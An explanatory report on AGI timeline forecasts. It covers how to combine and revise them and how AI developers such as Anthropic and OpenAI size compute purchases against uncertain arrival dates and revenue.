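| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Standing goal | A fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 |

OpenAI's date seems to be a forecast as well as a goal. In September, Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* reported that OpenAI had predicted AI capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months, which also points to March 2028. Amodei bases his forecast on the automation of coding and the feedback loop in AI research. At Davos in January, he said that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, or by January 2027 at the latest, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*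 (2026).

Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, now expects advanced AI much sooner than he did in 2023. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2023) records his estimates for transformative AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarizes his reasons. AI had become much better at research in mathematics and computer science, and METR had reported the acceleration at Anthropic. Christiano thinks that automating the rest of the research could then compress ten years of progress into one. He is still very uncertain, and in September his range for full automation was several months to several years.

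Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", whereas the AI Futures Project considers it likely. He thinks METR's report contained roughly what anyone following Anthropic and OpenAI should have expected, so people who changed their dates sharply in November should have done so sooner. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

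In August, before METR's assessment, Patel interviewed another safety researcher in *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt's median dates were about 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and about 2033 for AI better than humans at any job. These medians are two or three years apart, yet Greenblatt expected the second milestone probably within a year of the first. Both can be true because a minority of scenarios with very long delays can push the later median out. A developer that subtracts one published median from another may therefore overestimate the time the forecaster expects between milestones.

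### Reasons for expecting a later date

Some of the best-known sceptical forecasts are out of date. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would need another decade to work. Two months later he tried newer coding agents and wrote that they were transforming his profession, according to 80,000 Hours. TechBullion still listed the decade as his view in 2026. He had changed his mind about programming, however, and didn't give a new date for AGI.

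In 2025, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that AGI would arrive in the 2040s or later. He has long argued that language models don't learn how the physical world works and that AGI will need a different design. He has since started a company to build one, so he too would benefit from being right.

Other sceptics emphasize that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job through experience. This is still a plausible obstacle, but less of one than many people expected. The coding agents that impressed Karpathy arrived without visible progress on continual learning. Sceptics also argued that reasoning models had improved mostly by reasoning for longer, which needs more chips each time. By July, 80,000 Hours thought this had mattered less than people had believed.

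The argument about resources has held up better. AI has grown quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy. At current rates, there won't be much left to take by about 2032, and training a single model at the next scale might cost $1 trillion or more. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress could slow considerably. A forecaster can therefore reasonably believe both that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 and that the wait could be long if it doesn't.

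### How accurate these sources have been

The longest formal test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* analyses the first 38 questions to be settled. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

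Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the questions they were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the existing trend. The tournament also doesn't help identify whose long-range views to trust, because accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risks by 2100.

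More recent results show a similar bias. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, whose own forecasts were too slow, suggests that reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

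The record of individual predictions looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September, only one of the five predictions that had come due had come true. The misses, by Musk, Amodei, Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, were all too early. But the site picks the most prominent predictions and counts a near miss the same as a bad one. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, so Amodei was perhaps only months early about his own company. Hinton, by contrast, had expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021.

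A planner can use Todd's correction to roughly adjust OpenAI's date. If the wait from September 2026 is one to three times the predicted 18 months, the automated researcher arrives between March 2028 and March 2031. The correction comes from short-range predictions made during a period of rapid progress, so applying it to much longer-range predictions would be risky.

Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. The project's own staff overcorrected. In February 2026 they judged that progress was about two-thirds as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario and moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032, Observer reports. Nine months later they moved it earlier again.

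A forecaster's interests also matter. Executives whose companies need enormous investment benefit when investors believe AGI is near. Campaigners for a slowdown also have a reason to stress early dates, since a distant danger is easier to ignore. Agreement between these two groups on an early date is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people with opposite incentives. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but says that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to make the risk acceptable. That makes a sales motive unlikely, though his estimate could still be wrong. Academic researchers, who usually have less money at stake, put a Millennium Prize problem 27 years away.

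### Asking an AI instead

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. One person built it in under 150 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

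In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the July comparison. The human scores came from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. An earlier model's forecasts had also correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so it may have been copying them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but these are reasonable complaints.

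Newer contests with fresh human forecasts partly address the first complaint. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be luck. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

These contests cover questions that are settled within months. An AGI forecast is different in at least three ways, according to the experts whom Astral Codex Ten interviewed in November:

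- It looks years ahead, and nobody has had time to test AI forecasters at that range.
- It is usually conditional, for example on nobody slowing development. About a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.
- It concerns AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating. Earlier in the summer, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

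One bad surprise doesn't prove much, since events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time. Forecasting errors about AI also tend to come in clusters, because its abilities improve together. But good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly for a technology that keeps doing things for the first time. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster just gives higher numbers for every AI question without working out what fast progress would lead to.

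A developer can still use these systems for short-range questions in its plan, such as whether a supplier will deliver chips by June or a rival will release a model this quarter. FutureSearch, one of the firms selling such forecasts, takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars per question, whereas a human team can take a week and charge over $10,000. At that price, the developer could buy hundreds of three-month forecasts of AI progress and record them. It could then measure the size and direction of their errors before relying on the same system to predict when AGI will arrive.

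## Combining the forecasts and revising them

As of December 2026, one serious forecast has AGI probably arriving in 2027, and another puts it after 2050. A developer can combine several forecasts into one distribution. If it relies on only one, it ignores what the other forecasters know and has to rewrite its plan whenever that forecaster changes their mind. The arithmetic for combining forecasts is easy, and most of the work is in making them comparable.

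### Converting forecasts to one milestone

The planner first has to choose a milestone, which in this example is Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The planner then has to shift any forecast of an earlier milestone later by the estimated gap between the two. If F(t) is the chance that the earlier milestone arrives by date t, and the gap is g years, the chance that the later milestone arrives by t is F(t − g).

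For example, in August Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the last two dates, which he thought too confident. In April 2025, his colleague Eli Lifland had allowed one year between a similar coding milestone and AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Adding that year to Halstead's own forecast gives a 10% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2035.

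The gap is uncertain too. By January 2026, Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were about three years apart. A three-year gap would lower Halstead's figure for the end of 2030 from 60% to about 30%. A planner who thinks a one-year gap and a three-year gap are equally likely would average the two results and get 45%.

The forecasts' assumptions also have to match. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. The LEAP panel answered a question about what will actually happen, so its experts may already have allowed for a slowdown.

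### Averaging the probabilities

Next the planner gives each source a weight and averages the probabilities for each year. Averaging the median dates instead would hide how much the sources disagree. The AI Futures Project's median is around the end of 2027 and the LEAP experts' is about 2057. Those dates average to 2042, which doesn't show that one forecast gives an even chance of arrival within 13 months. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives about 25% by the end of 2027, which keeps the possibility of early arrival in the combined forecast.

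| Source | Weight | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | 40% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Time-horizon trend | 40% | 5% | 40% | 75% |
| LEAP experts, April and May | 20% | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Weighted average | | 22% | 49% | 69% |

Several of these inputs are judgments. The 50% is the middle of the AI Futures Project's published range of 35–65%. In November the project gave no figures for the later dates, so the example raises Halstead's 60% and 80% to reflect the team's move towards earlier dates. The trend implies year-long software tasks in May 2029 or May 2031, depending on the doubling time, and the example adds a year to reach the milestone. It also leaves a 25% chance that the milestone has still not been reached in 2035, since software skill may not carry over to other work. For the LEAP figures, the example extrapolates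 backwards from the panel's forecast of 20% by 2039.

The weights are also judgments. The AI Futures Project has the most recent evidence, but METR's findings were far from what its model predicted. The LEAP experts cover more fields, but they answered months earlier and have underestimated AI before. A good record on short-range questions is of limited help in setting the weights. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect fast progress but think benchmarks mean little. Benchmark results can show that someone in the first group is wrong, but they can't settle much about the second group's forecasts.

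### Adding the chance of a slowdown

A slowdown should have its own branch, because governments and companies decide whether it happens, and the technical evidence in the table tells a planner little about their decisions. Let F(t) now be the weighted average, s the chance of a slowdown and d its length in years:

P(by t) = (1 − s)F(t) + sF(t − d)

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a two-year slowdown. For the end of 2027, the formula uses F for the end of 2025, which is zero because the milestone hadn't arrived by then. Drawing straight lines between the dates in the table gives 31% for the end of 2028 and 61% for the end of 2033.

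- End of 2027: 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 0% = 18%
- End of 2030: 0.8 × 49% + 0.2 × 31% = 45%
- End of 2035: 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 61% = 67%

If the chance of a slowdown were 50%, the results would be 11%, 40% and 65%. A two-year slowdown matters a lot to somebody planning for 2027 but hardly at all to somebody planning for 2035.

The announced length of a pause is a poor guide to d. Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying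 would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, but they used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

Even so, five months could matter in the near term. If the chance of arrival builds up evenly over 2027, a five-month delay that is certain to occur cuts the chance of arrival by the end of that year from 22% to 13%. The 2030 figure falls only from 49% to 45%.

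A two-year slowdown would need much stronger measures. The AI Futures Project wants an international agreement lasting many years. A 20% chance of a ten-year slowdown would lower the figure for 2035 to 55%.

The formula treats the slowdown as unrelated to the speed of progress, which is probably wrong. Governments are more likely to step in if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so slowdowns should occur mostly in scenarios where AGI would otherwise arrive early. This link also makes it hard to ask forecasters for the inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. When a planner asks for AGI's arrival date if governments slow it down, a forecaster could sensibly give an early one, because a slowdown would be a sign that AGI was close. But the planner needs the causal answer, which is how much the slowdown would delay AGI.

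### Changing the weights

The next table keeps the 20% chance of a two-year slowdown and changes only the weights.

| Weights (AI Futures Project / trend / LEAP) | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 29% | 61% | 78% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 18% | 45% | 67% |
| 10 / 40 / 50 | 6% | 24% | 45% |

The choice of weights changes the 2027 figure by a factor of almost five, so a planner who reports only the 18% to the board is hiding most of the uncertainty. In all three rows, the 2027 probability is too high to ignore, but arrival by 2035 is not certain enough to assume.

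### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The planner will have to revise this distribution, and the AI Futures Project is an example of how that can go. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, but their medians were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

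The project's later median dates for the Automated Coder were:

| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2027 |

The last row is an inference from the dates the forecasters gave in November for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They expect it in 2027, and the Automated Coder should come before it.

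In December 2025, the dates moved later mainly because the forecasters corrected their model. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of a five-year difference between the old and new versions to a lower estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up progress. The old estimate was too high because the model ignored that software improvements get harder to find and also contained a bug. Slower expected growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new estimates of the time-horizon trend added roughly a year each.

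In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier, citing METR's revised task set, results for three new models and the rapid spread of coding agents. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by six months, without any change in the speed of progress.

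In August 2026, the forecasters added their methods based on coding uplift and revenue, and the dates moved only a little earlier. They also compared events with their scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the estimate was 70–90%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-center construction, while the uplift to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction.

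**November 2026.** METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the return to 2027. The forecasters calculated that AI was now speeding up progress more than in the scenario, which put reality five months ahead of it. Within a year, the scenario's figure for AI's uplift to research had gone from seeming far too high to seeming too low. Some of that change probably came from new ways of estimating the speed-up rather than from the speed-up itself. The revision was also much bigger for Lifland, whose date for the Automated Coder moved by at least two years, than for Kokotajlo, who already expected it in November 2027.

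### Good updating or overreaction

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because that would be a reason to revise now. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later four times between January 2025 and January 2026, from 2027 to December 2030, and then earlier three times in 2026. Some drift to later dates is normal, since each month without AGI rules out the earliest possibilities, but it can't account for a shift of more than three years in one year. Runs of revisions in one direction look more like the work of someone who moves too little each time than someone who overreacts, who would tend to move too far and then back, although seven revisions are too few to be sure.

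Thezvi's complaint that people revised their dates too late fits this pattern. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times.

There is also a case that the November jump was an overreaction, because it relied heavily on one report whose best evidence is secret. Two weeks later, OpenAI published richer data about itself, and Mother Jones reports that on a similar measure the company found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Relying on one input has gone wrong before. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median of 2050, assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. According to a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the 30% came primarily from one paper.

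A developer that records probabilities for fixed dates can check whether it overreacts to evidence. If a forecaster starts at probability p and uses evidence consistently, the sum of the squared changes in the forecast until the question is settled should average p(1 − p). Suppose a planner's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 goes from 30% to 10%, 20%, 25% and then 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.115, and the final move from 50% to either 0% or 100% will add 0.25. The total of 0.365 is well above the expected 0.21. This result on one question doesn't prove that the planner overreacts, but the same result on ten unrelated questions would strongly suggest it.

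The AI Futures Project had decent reasons for each revision, but a developer shouldn't change its own forecast by the same amount. Pooling the project's forecast with others reduces the effect of each revision. If the project raises its probability of AGI by the end of 2027 from 10% to 50% and its forecast has a weight of 40%, the developer's probability rises by 16 percentage points, before allowing for any slowdown.

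### Errors to watch for

The easiest mistake in combining forecasts is to count the same evidence several times. METR's report changed the forecasts of Lifland, Christiano and Davidson, so a planner who enters all three as separate sources counts the report three times. Models can overlap too. In February a METR researcher predicted 99% automation of AI research by about 2032, using a model that METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027, quoted on Astral Codex Ten, is not independent support for the 22% in the example, because he co-wrote *AI 2027*.

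Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that coding uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased. A planner can reduce this risk by grouping sources that share their main evidence, giving each group one weight, and dividing it among the sources.

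Mixing up milestones or statistics is just as common. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported the December revision as a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that press reports like this one had compared the old scenario's most likely year with the new model's output for Lifland's median inputs. A fair comparison uses the same person's median for the same milestone. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

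### Planning for both early and late arrival

The most serious mistake is to plan for the median alone. In the worked example, the median is early 2032, but there is an 18% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 and a 33% chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2035. Slightly more than half of the probability therefore lies outside the years 2028 to 2035. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on 2027 and has no fallback.

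Planning for the whole range also helps because the early end can be steadier than the median. Between December and August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from 2032 to January 2030, but the date by which he gave it a 10% chance of arriving stayed at mid-2027. His 90% date in August was October 2070. A developer that prepared for his early date in December would have had little to change in August, while one that planned around his median would have had to start again.

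To decide what to do now, a developer can compare the cost of preparing early with the loss it would avoid. It should act now if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the milestone arrives before the company could otherwise get ready, L is the loss if it does, and C is the extra cost of acting now instead of waiting. Suppose better security costs $200 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss from the theft of a model. With p at 18%, the expected saving is $900 million. Even with p at 6%, the lowest figure in the table of weights, it is $300 million, so the company can buy the security without settling the argument about dates. Now suppose that reorganizing the research department around AI costs $400 million and would avoid a $2 billion loss. The expected saving is $120 million at 6%, $360 million at 18% and $580 million at 29%. Here the weights decide the answer, so better forecasting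 is worth paying for.

| Decision | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security for models and research secrets | Now | It takes a long time to build, and nobody can undo a theft |
| Who may halt the research, and on what evidence | Now | It costs little, and managers will have more at stake later |
| Measuring how engineers perform without AI | Now | Nobody can go back and collect the baseline |
| Options on future compute | Now | Suppliers need notice, and an option limits the loss if AGI is late |
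| Large cuts to research staff | Later | The company can't quickly rebuild a team if progress stalls |
| Debt that only AGI revenue could repay | Later, if at all | There may be no such revenue by 2035 |
| The exact formula for sharing gains | Later | The size of the gains is unknown, though the company can commit to the principle now |

A decision that can wait still needs a trigger, or managers will keep putting it off. One rule might be that the board considers staff cuts once an outside auditor has confirmed an Automated Coder for two quarters in a row. The trigger for deciding on the research reorganization might be a pooled chance above 25% that AGI arrives within 18 months.

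## Buying computing capacity before the date is known

A developer has to buy compute before AGI looks close, although it can wait until then to cut staff. Building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, and Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A developer that wants chips for the start of 2028 therefore has to order them about now. Whether it can pay for the chips will depend on when capable systems arrive and how quickly customers start spending money on those systems.

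### Why Amodei doesn't buy more

In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why the company wasn't buying all the compute it could get. Amodei had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and Patel thought such AI would be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less so about the revenue. Even if the AI arrived on time, the trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or perhaps even five. After an AI invents a cure, somebody still has to manufacture it and regulators have to approve it.

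Amodei used Anthropic's revenue as an example. It had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion, annualized, at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that expected this might order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years. If its revenue was then only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

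The example is harsher than necessary because it assumes the company spends all its expected revenue on compute. Later in the interview, Amodei describes a toy model in which $100 billion of compute, half for customers and half for training, supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would buy $667 billion of compute, and if it took in only $800 billion, it would still earn $133 billion more than it spent on compute. Amodei's main point still holds, because if growth came a year late and revenue was still $100 billion, the company would lose $567 billion in a single year.

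Patel objected that if customers were slow, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research, and that a developer that holds back may lose to a rival that doesn't. Amodei answered that extra research compute brings diminishing returns. Patel still thought this caution suited somebody who expects the trillions to be ten years away. But a company could be this cautious and expect them sooner, because the size of its order also depends on how much it can afford to lose.

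### The ordering rule

This is a version of the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to order the morning's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The standard solution is to keep ordering until:

chance that the order meets all demand = profit lost per unit short / (profit lost per unit short + cost wasted per unit over)

At that point, the expected profit from using the last unit ordered equals the expected loss from demand being too low to use it.

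A hypothetical developer has revenue of $30 billion a year, which will grow either threefold or tenfold by the time its chips arrive. In Amodei's toy model, each $1 of compute for customers supports $3 of revenue. Buying $1 too little compute therefore loses $2 of profit, while buying $1 too much wastes $1. This makes the target chance of having enough compute to meet demand 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%.

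- With threefold growth, revenue is $90 billion and customers need $30 billion of compute.
- With tenfold growth, revenue is $300 billion and customers need $100 billion of compute.

Suppose the two are equally likely. A $30 billion order meets all demand only 50% of the time, below the 67% threshold, so the developer should place the $100 billion order instead. The larger order also has the higher average profit. It either loses $10 billion or makes $200 billion, an average of $95 billion, while the smaller order makes $60 billion either way. With these margins, the developer should place the larger order whenever it thinks tenfold growth has more than a one-in-three chance.

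The AGI forecast affects the order through the chance of tenfold growth. The pooled forecast in the previous section gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, or between 6% and 29% with other weights. If tenfold growth required such AI, the developer should buy for threefold growth under every set of weights, even before allowing for slow customers. But tenfold growth has happened without it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put Anthropic's growth at ten times a year and OpenAI's at three to four. The developer's own sales are therefore at least as relevant to the order as its AGI forecast.

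The target also depends on the chip market. If the developer can rent extra compute at short notice for twice the contract price, each $1 of shortage costs it only $1 of profit. The target then falls to 50%, and the two orders are equally good. But short-term prices tend to rise when everyone is short of compute. Todd found in the spring that rental prices had risen 30% in four months, whereas they had historically fallen by about 30% a year.

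Researchers can train models on spare compute, so it still has some value. If that use is worth 40 cents per dollar spent, the target rises to 2 / 2.6, or 77%.

### Adding a bankruptcy limit

The rule maximizes average profit, but following it could bankrupt the company in the bad case. Suppose the invented developer has $40 billion in cash, spends $30 billion a year on research compute, and has to sign three-year contracts. If it orders another $100 billion a year of compute to serve customers and revenue stays at $90 billion, it loses 100 + 30 − 90 = $40 billion a year and runs out of cash after 12 months.

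To survive all three years, its annual order for customers, Q, in billions of dollars, has to satisfy:

3 × (Q + 30 − 90) ≤ 40

The largest safe order is therefore about $73 billion. Limiting the order to that amount lowers average first-year profit on customer compute from $95 billion to about $82 billion, but keeps the developer solvent in the threefold case. Staying solvent in a worse case would cost much more.

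| Worst case to survive | Annual revenue | Largest safe order |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold growth | $90 billion | $73 billion |
| Twofold growth | $60 billion | $43 billion |
| No growth | $30 billion | $13 billion |

The last order barely covers existing customers, who already need $10 billion of compute. These limits leave out wages and all other costs, so the real limits would be lower. Using spare compute for research doesn't raise the limits, because training runs bring in no money that year.

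A right to cancel helps more. Suppose the developer orders $70 billion firmly and another $30 billion that it can cancel with 90 days' notice, at a 20% premium. If revenue stays at $90 billion, it pays $9 billion for the notice period and loses $10 billion a year on the remaining capacity, $39 billion in all, so it survives. If revenue grows tenfold, it can serve all its customers. Average first-year profit is about $102 billion, more than with the firm order of $100 billion. Suppliers won't always offer such terms, especially when chips are scarce.

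### What Anthropic and OpenAI ordered

Anthropic at first bought too little computing capacity. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*). Despite the article's title, that means revenue roughly tripled in three months. Anthropic tightened usage limits and then rented all of Colossus 1, a data center built by Elon Musk's xAI. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, though software bugs were partly to blame.

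In the third quarter, demand again exceeded capacity, and Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that the company earned $1.70 for each dollar of compute that quarter, down from $2.08 in the second. The higher compute costs and a $2 billion charge for matching donations helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

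Anthropic's margins also suggest that running short of compute costs it more than in Amodei's toy model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers and took in $16.3 billion. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or about $4.50 for each dollar spent on serving. That gives a target of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%, so the large order would make sense if the chance of tenfold growth were above 18%. Margins would probably shrink if compute became plentiful, but on these figures the fear of bankruptcy justifies caution much better than expected profit does.

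By November Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on data centers and chips. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest running to 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with termination rights. Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use, but from March it can leave its contract with SpaceX's AI unit on 90 days' notice.

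OpenAI made a bigger bet. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo that OpenAI sent investors in April with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, compared with the 1.4 it estimated Anthropic had, and planned to have 30 by 2030. Kim thought Altman's bet had been right, since Anthropic was rationing its customers' usage.

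By December the bet looked worse. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI had committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade.

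| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $68 billion (third quarter) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Commitments through 2030 | $447.5 billion | About $750 billion |
| Average per year | $105 billion | $176 billion |
| Yearly commitments compared with revenue | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Cash and similar assets, end of September | $132 billion | More than $130 billion |

For simplicity, the yearly averages assume even payments from October 2026. At $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, $105 billion a year would support about $180 billion of revenue, which is slightly less than Anthropic's 2028 target of $190–200 billion and under three times its present revenue. Anthropic's compute orders therefore fit Amodei's argument quite well, because they require roughly threefold growth over two years, far less than tenfold. The plan could still fail, and Seaport Research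 Partners analyst Jay Goldberg expects a quarter or two of profit followed by more losses.

OpenAI needs its revenue to grow 3.5 times to cover the compute, before paying its staff. At its old growth rate, that would take about a year. OpenAI says its business revenue doubled in the third quarter, and two flat months aren't enough to show that the bet has failed. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate, $130 billion would last just under three years.

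The plateau shows a risk of planning purchases from an AGI forecast alone. A developer could predict AGI's arrival correctly and still go bankrupt because customers preferred a competitor's product. AI as a whole kept improving in the autumn, but OpenAI's customers were lukewarm about one model, and Anthropic and Google had good alternatives.

### Who pays if the forecast is wrong

Developers pass some of this risk to the companies that build data centers. By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). That consisted of $1.3 trillion in leases that hadn't started and $1.9 trillion in other orders, some of them for things like content deals. The total presumably includes some buildings that Anthropic and OpenAI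 have promised to rent, so adding it to the developers' commitments would count those buildings twice.

Oracle is particularly exposed. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to a five-year, $300 billion deal with Oracle, as Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) recounts. But Oracle's data-center leases generally run 15 to 19 years, according to CNA's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*. If OpenAI doesn't renew, Oracle could owe rent for another decade or more and would have to find other customers for the buildings.

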